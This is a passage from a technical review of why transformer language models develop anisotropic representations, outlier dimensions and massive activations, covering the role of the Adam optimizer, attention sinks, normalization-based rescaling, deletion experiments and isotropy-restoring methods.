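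Rare words are therefore not necessary for a shared offset. Godey and colleagues suggest that attention causes the offset. In an attention layer, each token's activation produces a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$, and the score $q_i \cdot k_j$ determines how much token $i$ draws from token $j$. A softmax converts each token's scores into weights that sum to 1. In BERT checkpoints, the average query and average key drifted along a common line during training, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. Attention became sharper over the same period, concentrating on fewer tokens. They propose that the drift makes sharp attention possible by increasing the dot products.

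One step in this argument is doubtful. Write each query and key as an average plus a deviation, $q_i = \bar q + \tilde q_i$ and $k_j = \bar k + \tilde k_j$. The score is then

$$q_i\cdot k_j = \bar q\cdot\bar k + \tilde q_i\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\tilde k_j + \tilde q_i\cdot\tilde k_j .$$

Adding the same amount to all of token $i$'s scores doesn't change its attention weights after softmax, so $\bar q\cdot\bar k$ and $\tilde q_i\cdot\bar k$ have no effect. Godey and colleagues show that $\bar q\cdot\bar k$, the product of the averages, grows, but this growth can't sharpen attention by itself. The term $\bar q\cdot\tilde k_j$ can, because it raises the scores of the same tokens $j$ for every query. A shared offset in the queries, but not in the keys, could therefore help a model attend to a fixed set of tokens whatever the content.

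Godey and colleagues also added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block. Attention sharpened as the vector got longer, though only slightly while the vector was short, and the outputs always had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. A block can therefore pass on an offset and add to it before any training. They acknowledge that their results are correlations and don't prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

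They call anisotropy inherent in their title, but Machina and Mercer's result for Pythia suggests otherwise. However, in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found that the tokens in Pythia's residual stream all point in nearly the same direction, and that these models also develop large outlier dimensions. The two findings may describe different parts of the model, since untied tables could improve isotropy near the output while the middle layers remain strongly offset.

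The middle layers can also build up their own offset. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the ratio of the mean activation's length to the typical length of an activation in Qwen3-0.6B. The ratio generally rose during training, most in the early and middle layers. Early in training, both attention and MLP layers increased it. Later, the increase came mainly from the MLP layers, while attention mostly changed the offset's direction.

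This growing offset also accounted for most of the extreme values. Cao and colleagues took the largest 0.1% of entries in a deep layer and split each into the coordinate's average and the token's deviation from it. Early in training, the average contributed almost nothing to the squared value, but by the end it typically contributed about 95%. By then, most of the extreme values were in outlier dimensions that are nearly constant across tokens, which centring removes.

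Cao and colleagues also stress that the mean lines up almost perfectly with the activations' dominant direction, with a cosine near 0.99. But they computed the dominant direction without centring the data, so a long enough mean vector sets that direction almost by definition. The alignment therefore doesn't show that tokens vary a lot along it.

### Directions that are already large

An offset can't explain why activations spread so unevenly around their mean. A 2026 account starts from how gradients reach the weights. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the result, then the gradient for $W$ over a set of tokens is

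$$\nabla_W = \sum_j \delta_j\, x_j^{\top}.$$

Each term in the gradient contains the activation. If the inputs vary ten times as much along one direction as along another, the weights applied to the first direction tend to get gradients about ten times as large.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, develop this into a theory of training. They assume that the activations near a common token lie on a gently curved surface. At a small distance $t$ from the centre, movement along the surface has size $t$, while the deviation due to curvature has size about $t^2$. Gradients along the surface are therefore larger by a factor of about $1/t$. Layers learn to rely on those directions and write more into them, which increases the gradients there further. The effect should be strongest for frequent words, whose vectors stay within a small region.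 In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of more frequent words did tend to move less during training (the correlation with log frequency was about −0.5).

To test the theory, they took the main directions of variation in the activations early in training and measured how much of the gradient fell along them. In ten models, these directions usually received far more gradient per dimension than an equal number of other directions, often at least ten times as much. The effect weakened with training. In the last layer of EuroBERT-210m, for instance, the ratio fell from 18.6 early on to 1.66 late in training.

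Much of this result follows from the formula for $\nabla_W$. The gradient is a sum of terms that each contain an activation, so it will normally be largest in the directions where the activations vary most, whether or not they lie on a curved surface. The experiment confirms that high-variance directions get large updates, but it hardly tests the geometric part of the theory. It also doesn't show that these updates make the variance more uneven, although that is plausible. Since Bernas and colleagues centred the activations first, their results concern uneven variance, not the mean offset.

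### Why Adam depends on the axes and SGD does not

None of these mechanisms favours one coordinate over another. The scores in the output layer and in attention are dot products, which don't change when both vectors are rotated, and the formula for $\nabla_W$ also holds in rotated axes. These mechanisms could produce a long offset or a stretched cloud, but if its direction were random, a large value would be spread over hundreds of coordinates. Outlier dimensions therefore require something that treats the coordinates separately.

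SGD doesn't. It changes the weights $w$ by a multiple of their gradient $g$:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, g .$$

If we store the weights in rotated axes, as $w' = Rw$, their gradient becomes $Rg$ and the SGD step becomes $-\eta Rg$, which is the original step rotated. Training therefore takes the same path and ends with the same model in different coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves this for SGD without momentum and states that it also holds with momentum.

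Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The optimizer squares, takes roots and divides separately for each weight. Squaring the entries of a vector and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first, so the path that training takes depends on the choice of axes.

An example with two weights shows that Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient is $(1, 0.1)$ and the constant $\epsilon$ is negligible. On Adam's first step, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is the sign of each gradient entry, so the step is $-\eta(1, 1)$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(0.64, 0.78)$. Its signs are still $(1, 1)$, so Adam takes the step $-\eta(1, 1)$ in the new axes, which is $-\eta(1.41, 0)$ in the original ones. The loss and gradient are the same, but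 the step's direction has changed by 45 degrees. SGD would move along $-(1, 0.1)$ in both cases.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows the effect inside a transformer. The scores in an attention head depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so rotating both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Singh trained pairs of models that initially differed only by such rotations. The two models stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. The only changes of axes that don't affect Adam are reorderings and sign flips. Some newer optimizers, including Muon, behave like gradient descent in this respect.

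Each matrix that writes to the residual stream has one set of weights per coordinate, so the weight axes that are special under Adam are also the stream's coordinates. This explains how outliers could line up with single coordinates, but not why a few coordinates become so large. In the example, Adam made the two entries of the step more equal than they were in the gradient, which would lower kurtosis rather than raise it. The outliers must come from how steps accumulate over training, which nobody has fully explained. When He and colleagues broke down the change in kurtosis at each step by powers of the learning rate, they found that the main driver was the smaller corrections to the leading term, rather than the leading term itself.

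### Models trained with rotated layers

The evidence that Adam causes outlier dimensions began with ruling out other causes. Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream, and counted any value with magnitude above 6 as an outlier. Over 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer had at least one outlier. This count includes massive activations as well as outlier dimensions, because a coordinate needs to exceed the threshold only once. Average kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

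They first tested whether normalization causes the outliers. LayerNorm subtracts the average over all coordinates and applies a separate gain to each one, and both steps depend on the choice of axes. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector. The model trained just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

They then tested numerical precision as a possible cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a very large number to a very small one loses some of the small number's digits. A model might therefore do better to keep large and small quantities in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model barely affects its loss, so the forward computation doesn't depend on the native axes. To test whether rounding matters during training, they used the models trained with built-in rotations,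 which performed as well as the ordinary one. One used the same rotation wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the other used a different rotation at every point.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's axes | Kurtosis in the axes where layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | the same axes |
| One shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as high as in the ordinary model |
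| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | close to 3, slightly higher in early layers |

The shared-rotation model is the same as an ordinary model, except for rounding, in the axes where its layers compute, because the two rotations cancel when one layer writes and the next one reads. As expected, the outliers reappeared in those axes. The stream stored its numbers in rotated axes that had no outliers, so this is strong evidence against the precision theory.

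The model with independent rotations gives better evidence about the cause, because its layers share no set of axes. Each layer could still have favoured its own axes, but the outliers almost disappeared. Outliers therefore seem to need many layers whose weights favour the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the Adam optimizer was the most likely remaining cause, but said they had not proved it.

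A direct test is to train the same model with both optimizers. On TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, a transformer with 12 million parameters ends up with an excess kurtosis above 100 when trained with Adam, but the value stays at about 0 throughout training with SGD and momentum. SGD needs roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the runs also differ in length. The longer training probably isn't what removes the outliers, since He and colleagues also found fewer of them with SGD in a small image classifier that both optimizers trained about equally fast.

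### How the offset and the optimizer combine

He et al. studied many more design choices, mostly in models of about 130 million parameters. They averaged each coordinate's squared value over all tokens, then computed kurtosis across coordinates. This version of kurtosis is 1 when all coordinates are the same size and equals the number of coordinates when all but one are zero.

Experiments confirmed that changing the type of normalization doesn't prevent outliers, which appeared even in a version with no learned gains. Removing normalization worked much better. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis in the worst layer peaked above 1,000 with LayerNorm and at around 20 without it, with equally good predictions. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis across layers exceeded 600 with normalization, while the peak without it stayed below 10. But the design without normalization also scales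 down each layer's contribution to the stream and limits the attention scores. Scaling down the contributions reduces outliers even with normalization, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of normalization.

Lowering the learning rate also reduced outliers, as did raising $\epsilon$, which makes Adam's scaling less sensitive to small gradients. They also tried SOAP, which *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) describes as Adam run in rotated axes that follow the main directions of each matrix's gradient. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, replacing Adam with SOAP cut average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved predictions. This fits the result for independent rotations. SOAP still scales each direction separately, but each matrix has its own axes, which change during training, so the layers have no common coordinates in which outliers can build up.

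He and colleagues also derived an identity that connects outlier dimensions with the shared offset. Scale the activations so that their average squared entry is 1, let $d$ be the number of coordinates, and let $C_{ij}$ be the average product of coordinates $i$ and $j$ over all tokens. Then

$$d\cdot\text{kurtosis} + \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot y)^2\big],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two randomly chosen tokens. If all tokens point in nearly the same direction, the right-hand side is large, so something on the left must be large as well. It could be kurtosis, or it could be the correlations between coordinates.

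If every token has exactly the same activation, the activations consist only of the shared offset, and the right-hand side is $d^2$. If the offset has equal size on every coordinate, kurtosis is 1 and the correlations make up nearly all of the total. If the offset lies entirely on one coordinate, kurtosis is $d$ and there are no correlations. Both cases have the same average cosine. A shared offset makes extreme outlier dimensions possible but doesn't determine whether they appear.

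In the models that He and colleagues trained with Adam, kurtosis and the average similarity between tokens rose and fell together. The layer whose kurtosis passed 1,000 also had the highest average similarity, above 0.8. They add that this link depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately. Most likely, then, several parts of training produce a shared offset, and Adam concentrates it on a few coordinates. This would also explain the outliers in Qwen3-0.6B, which consisted mostly of offset.

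### What small models leave open

The evidence against Adam is strongest in models far smaller than the best ones. Few studies compare Adam with SGD, because SGD trains language models so slowly. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring language models on one public index and finds that every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam or Muon. Even the models that used Muon trained their bias terms with a form of Adam, so no leading model can serve as a control trained entirely without Adam.

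He and colleagues also trained their larger, 7-billion-parameter models on only 6 billion tokens. Severe outliers still appeared, but de Varda and colleagues found that Pythia's preference for its native axes grew mostly after 60 billion tokens. That preference may develop at a different time from outliers, because it was measured by how well coordinates match between models rather than by how extreme their values are. Either way, a short run can't show whether a change to the optimizer keeps working over a full training run.

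Model size may also matter. Earlier measurements suggested that outliers appear only inconsistently in models as small as the one Elhage and colleagues used, and become systematic at around 7 billion parameters. The more recent experiments found many outliers in small models, so a sharp threshold now seems unlikely. But large models could still develop outliers for reasons that don't apply to small ones, or come to use outliers that began as a side effect.

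Finally, the TinyStories comparison measured only kurtosis. A model trained with SGD could have a long offset and very uneven variance in directions unrelated to its axes and still have an excess kurtosis of about 0. The token-vector experiments suggest that SGD prevents the offset that comes from the output layer, but no comparable test exists for uneven variance or for an offset that builds up in the middle layers.

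## What outlier dimensions do in a trained model

A model can come to depend on its outlier dimensions, whatever produced them. Researchers first noticed this when they set these dimensions to zero in trained models and predictions became much worse. Such experiments show that the model can't run normally without the outlier values, but not what the values do or whether they need to be so large.

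### Setting outlier dimensions to zero

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) worked mainly with BERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Every BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, so setting a coordinate's gain and offset to zero removes that coordinate from the layer's output. They looked for coordinates whose gain and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. BERT-base had two, 308 and 381. Removing both from all 12 layers changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

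Deleting outlier coordinates 308 and 381 raised BERT's prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while deleting two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Deleting outlier coordinates from the related model RoBERTa raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85. Copies of BERT that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a single task, also got worse. Their accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by 28 points. The two BERT coordinates affected different tasks most. Deleting 308 alone lowered the score on a sentence similarity test by 23 points and on a grammar test by 2, whereas deleting 381 alone lowered them by 4 and 22.

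Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the experiment and examined what had changed inside BERT. Many attention heads in the intact model put much of their weight on punctuation and on the special tokens that mark where a text begins and ends. When the researchers deleted the outliers, this pattern disappeared from the example they plotted. The damaged model also predicted common words too often and rare words too seldom.

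Three smaller BERT models were trained from scratch to test whether word frequency causes the outliers. For one of them, many common words in the training text were replaced with random rare ones. Deleting that model's worst outlier lowered its score on the sentence-pair task by 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 points for a model trained on normal text. But replacing the words also garbled the text and produced a weaker model, so the difference may have more than one cause.

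Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (*LLM.int8()*, 2022) found the same sensitivity in much larger models while working out how to run them with 8-bit numbers. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. No model of up to 13 billion parameters had more than seven outlier coordinates. A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outlier values on a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six coordinates. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by 600% to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random coordinates.

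These random controls are less informative than they look. An ordinary coordinate is usually close to zero already, so zeroing it barely changes the activation. An outlier can be 20 times larger, and Dettmers and colleagues report that almost all of theirs were either always positive or always negative. Later layers therefore never received a zero there in training. The model might fail because it has lost information about the text, or only because a nearly constant input has moved far from its usual value.

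### A default guess in the last layer

An outlier's effect is easiest to trace in the last layer, because the only remaining steps turn the activation into scores for the next token. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages and compared each model's prediction with the actual next token. They defined an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose median value ranks among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand coordinates, and most of these were not outliers in earlier layers.

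| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
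| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outliers made predictions less accurate but more varied. Keeping only the outliers and zeroing everything else made predictions less varied. With only its outliers, Pythia-12B predicted just 195 different tokens, choosing "the" 15,272 times and "a" 5,015 times. It was right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% with the same number of random coordinates instead.

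The score for token $i$ is the dot product of its output vector $e_i$ with the final activation $h$, so it splits into a part from the set of outlier coordinates $O$ and a part from the rest:

$$e_i\cdot h = \sum_{k\in O} e_{ik}h_k + \sum_{k\notin O} e_{ik}h_k$$

When Pythia-12B predicted a common word such as "the", its 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the word's score as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. But the outliers are large on most inputs, including those where the next word is rare. To predict a rare word, the model could change the outliers' values so that they count against common words, or it could leave them unchanged and outweigh them with the other dimensions.

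Macocco and colleagues tested this on tokens whose scores the outliers neither raise nor lower, such as "States". Whenever Pythia-12B predicted "States", the outliers still added about as much to the score for "the" as they normally do. "States" scored higher because the other coordinates added even more to its score. The outliers thus add a nearly fixed amount to the scores of common words, and the other coordinates outweigh it when a different word fits the context.

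If the outlier values were exactly constant, the first sum would be a fixed number for each token, and a table of learned offsets could replace it. The real values vary somewhat, and some correlate with how common the predicted token is. Still, this role mostly requires a constant and very little information about the text.

In saved checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the preference for common words appeared first, and the model's dependence on outlier dimensions for it grew slowly afterwards. At step 500 the model had only one outlier dimension, yet it already overused words like "the", "and" and "of". The number of outliers jumped to 22 at step 3,000 and 38 at step 4,000, but zeroing them at that stage lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The drop was 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 8.7 points at the end of training.

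The other three models don't fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B, the outliers' contributions to the scores roughly cancel out, and zeroing them changes little. Zeroing the outliers in StableLM 12B lowers its accuracy by 19 points, but its predictions become less varied, so its outliers must be doing something else.

BERT doesn't fit either, since deleting its outliers produced more common words. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference. Which layers are changed probably matters too. Puccetti and colleagues deleted coordinates in every layer, which disrupted attention, and a model that can't use context properly has little except word frequency to base its predictions on. Zeroing coordinates only in the last layer leaves attention intact, and Kovaleva and colleagues found that deleting BERT's outliers in that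 layer alone did little harm.

### Outlier dimensions that carry information about a task

Other outlier dimensions vary widely from text to text, and the variation can be informative. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, defined an outlier dimension as one with at least five times the average variance, which excludes a coordinate that is large but constant. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers each, then tried to predict the answer using only whether the highest-variance coordinate was above or below a threshold.

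In GPT-2, this single coordinate was 91.7% accurate at classifying whether film reviews were positive, compared with 91.8% for the full model. Across the five tasks, GPT-2 averaged 79.7% with one coordinate and 81.9% with all of them. The method worked much less well in BERT, where the average fell from 83.6% to 69.4%. In Pythia-410M, using one coordinate didn't lower accuracy on one task but lowered it by 24 points on another.

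Fine-tuning limits what this proves. It trains the model to make one yes-or-no distinction as clear as possible, and Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff found that coordinates with more variance generally did better at the task. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning, but their variance grew and their averages shrank. So fine-tuning can store the answer in a coordinate that was already an outlier. These results don't show whether the coordinate held anything useful beforehand. Either way, subtracting the average would keep this information, while deleting the coordinate would lose it.

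### From an extreme value to an attention sink

The role of massive activations, the extreme values that appear at only a few tokens, is better understood. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In a short text, LLaMA2-7B had at most four such values among about 40,000 at a given layer. They were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They averaged about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. Neither coordinate was among the model's ten outlier dimensions as Dettmers and colleagues defined them.

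The extreme values come from an MLP layer. Most recent models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two different readings of its normalized input $h$:

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\big], \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. For large positive $x$, $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ is almost equal to $x$, so the product grows with the square of the input. If a neuron takes one coordinate as input with both weights equal to 1, it outputs 0.73 for an input of 1 and about 77 for an input of 8.8.

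*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the outlier values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, where they stay because the stream is a running sum and the middle layers add very little to those coordinates. One or a few late blocks then add nearly opposite values, which cancel them before the final prediction. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's MLP creates them and the 31st layer's MLP removes them.

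In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a single coordinate of the MLP's input triggers massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is coordinate 894. In one sequence of five random tokens, this coordinate was 8.8 at the first token and never more than about 1 at the other four. They also fed the MLP random vectors and found that moving the largest entry to position 894 produced massive activations, while moving it to position 0 or 1742 did not. Almost all of the effect went through one MLP neuron, whose output weights are concentrated on the few coordinates that become massive.

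Mao and colleagues also correct the earlier account's assumption that SiLU leaves the whole input to the spike almost unchanged, which they found roughly true in only one of six models. The squaring doesn't depend on that assumption, because it needs only the neurons that receive a large positive input.

Normalization is the next step. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so before applying its gains RMSNorm divides a token with these two values by about

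$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2+1507^2}{4096}}\approx 46.$$

The two massive values become 55 and −32, and a typical entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The attention layer therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the token meant, with only two entries far from zero. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and change little in direction afterwards.

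Each attention head uses this vector to compute the token's key and its value, which is what the head passes on to other tokens. Since the vector is nearly constant, so are its key and value. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that most attention scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. After softmax, the tokens with massive activations get most of the attention, which makes them attention sinks.

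*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of attention sinks and discusses a common explanation for them. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. If ten ordinary tokens score 0 and the sink scores 5, the sink gets 94% of the attention. If one of the ordinary tokens is relevant and scores 8 instead, it gets 95% and the sink's share drops to about 5%.

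An attention head can use a sink to do nothing only if attending to the sink adds little to the head's output. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that sink tokens have unusually short value vectors, which would have this effect. Sun and colleagues describe the sink's contribution as a constant bias added to every token. The two descriptions are compatible, since a constant bias can be small.

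Sun and colleagues set the massive activations either to zero or to their average over many texts, intervening once, at the layer where the activations first appear. Earlier studies of outlier dimensions had not run this test.

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

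Setting a few activations to zero destroyed the model's performance, but fixing them at their averages had almost no effect. This means the model depends on their average values, and their small variations from text to text hardly matter.

Not every model needs massive activations. Sun and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value, unconnected to any token. These models performed as well as ordinary ones and developed no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that arranging the normalization differently suppresses massive activations but leaves attention sinks in place, and that either can be suppressed without making language modelling worse. Massive activations are therefore only one way to produce a sink.

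### Outliers as a volume control

Even models without massive activations have outlier dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has built-in learned attention sinks, and Qwen3-Next has gates that can reduce an attention head's output. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in ordinary tokens in either model, but some coordinates were still unusually large at nearly every token. In Qwen3-235B, which has neither mechanism, coordinate 1423 was an outlier dimension across most tokens and also had a massive activation at the first one. The two kinds of outlier can therefore share a coordinate, although they didn't in LLaMA2-7B.

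One hypothesis is that outlier dimensions control the size of all the other coordinates. RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square of the entries, so one large entry shrinks the rest. In an activation with 2,048 coordinates, suppose all but one have a typical size of 1. If the remaining coordinate is 45, RMSNorm scales the others to about 0.71. If it is 90, they shrink to about 0.45. A layer can therefore reduce the other coordinates that the next layer receives by changing only the outlier.

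The large coordinate would normally dominate the output, but its learned gain can prevent that. In a model with 24 billion parameters, most gains were near 1, while the gain for the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004. No entry can exceed $\sqrt{2048}\approx 45$ after division, so a gain of 0.004 leaves it at 0.18 or less. Qiu and colleagues express the combined effect as a bound on the typical size of the output:

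$$\text{output size} \le \lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest gain, $r$ is the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole activation, and $\epsilon$ is the outlier's gain relative to the largest. If $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the bound falls as the outlier grows. In the example, an outlier of 90 gives $r = 0.89$ and reduces the bound to 45% of its maximum.

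The algebra shows that outliers can work this way, but not that models use them this way. To find out, Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens each, varying how large the activations could get. "Gated attention" in the table means attention with built-in gates like those in Qwen3-Next.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
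| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 or 10 | – | training failed |
| Normalization replaced by a function of each coordinate alone | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, learned scaling before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

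Capping activations at 100 in the ordinary model made training fail, but with gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from losing attention sinks, and the outlier dimensions add a small benefit beyond that.

Replacing normalization raised the loss much more, but that result is harder to interpret because the replacement changes many things besides rescaling, and training with it succeeded only at a much lower learning rate. The models that He and colleagues trained without normalization predicted as well as ordinary ones, but they needed other changes to compensate.

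The learned scaling multiplies each coordinate by its own trained factor just before RMSNorm, so a coordinate can be modest in the residual stream but large enough during normalization to shrink the others. In one model, the outlier had partly moved from the activations into the weights. The factor for a single coordinate grew to 7.19, while the gain applied to it afterwards was only 0.06.

The gate after RMSNorm makes the outlier less necessary. A small network takes the normalized activation as input and multiplies each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1. In the 24-billion-parameter model, adding this gate raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. The RMSNorm gain furthest from 1 was now 0.73, so the model no longer had to suppress any coordinate almost completely.

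Qiu and colleagues also tried a simpler gate that multiplies the whole activation by a single number. This is a better test of the theory because the gate can only rescale all coordinates together, which is the function they attribute to outliers. It reduced the outliers about as much as the full gate did, and the loss stayed close to that of the model without it. This is good evidence that rescaling is part of what outlier dimensions do. The full gate's better predictions probably come from its finer control over individual coordinates. Qiu and colleagues do not explain why rescaling helps training.

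### What the deletion experiments prove

Rescaling complicates the early experiments further, because deleting an outlier changes every other coordinate at the next normalization. In the example with 2,048 coordinates, changing the outlier from 90 to zero makes all the others 2.2 times larger. A collapse could therefore come from lost information, a missing constant or the sudden change in scale. Replacing each outlier dimension with its average, as Sun and colleagues did for massive activations, would help separate these explanations. If the model kept working, it would need only the constant. If it failed, the variation would matter too, either because it carries information or because it controls the scale of the other coordinates.

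Deleting outlier dimensions also measures only how much the model's existing weights depend on them. Kovaleva and colleagues deleted BERT's two outliers before fine-tuning as well as after it. Deleting them afterwards lowered scores by 9 to 44 points, depending on the task, but deleting them first, so that the remaining weights could adjust, lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. These tasks are a lenient test, since even a BERT with random initial weights can learn them fairly well. Still, the comparison shows that much of the damage came from removing something the other weights had adapted to.

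An outlier dimension can therefore be a side effect of training and still have a function. If Adam concentrates a shared offset on a few coordinates early in training, every later update adapts the weights to those large values. Pythia-12B fits this account, because its outliers appeared thousands of steps before deleting them did much harm. Another model could perform the same function with learned offsets, extra attention keys or gates.

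A model could serve the same functions as outlier dimensions without concentrating them in single coordinates. The model that Elhage and colleagues trained with independent rotations had almost no outlier dimensions and predicted as well as an ordinary one. It may still have had a large offset, attention sinks and a default preference for common words, each spread over hundreds of coordinates. Kurtosis would not detect any of them, but a sparse autoencoder would still need to represent the offset, perhaps with a dictionary entry that is always active.

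## Methods that make representations more isotropic, and what they cost the model

If other mechanisms can replace outlier dimensions, a language model should be able to do without them and lose little performance. Several training methods are designed to eliminate these dimensions, and others reduce the offset or the uneven variance. How much a method harms performance depends partly on when it is applied. Transforming vectors after the model has computed them can't affect its predictions. Fine-tuning with a penalty changes activations that the existing weights rely on, while a change made at the start of training lets the weights adapt to it throughout.

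### Removing the offset and the largest directions after training

The oldest methods work on stored vectors. Mu and Viswanath (2018), in *All-but-the-Top*, subtracted the mean $\mu$ from a table of word vectors, found the principal axes $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of what was left, and removed the first few:

$$x' = (x-\mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(u_i^{\top}(x-\mu)\big)\,u_i$$

With $D = 0$, the method only centres the vectors. Each increase of $D$ by one removes another high-variance direction, along with any information it holds. The method assumes that these directions mostly encode how common a word is rather than what it means. Rudman and Eickhoff report that it improved Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of word vectors, on tests of word similarity. They add that later studies removed the top components from language models' last layers but tested little besides word similarity.

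Researchers have also whitened sentence vectors, and have whitened activations before training a sparse autoencoder on them. The evidence on whether more isotropic vectors work better is mixed. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely et al., 2024) cites studies in which reducing anisotropy improved performance on sentence comparison and multilingual tasks. It also cites work in which this didn't consistently help language understanding, and work suggesting that clustering benefits from more anisotropy.

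Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each task uses the vectors. A sentence similarity test usually compares cosines directly, so a few large directions can drown out the rest, and shrinking them changes the result. A trained classifier can compensate. If a linear classifier gives a whitened vector $z$ the score $w\cdot z$, then

$$w\cdot z = \big(\Sigma^{-1/2}w\big)\cdot x - \big(\Sigma^{-1/2}w\big)\cdot\mu .$$

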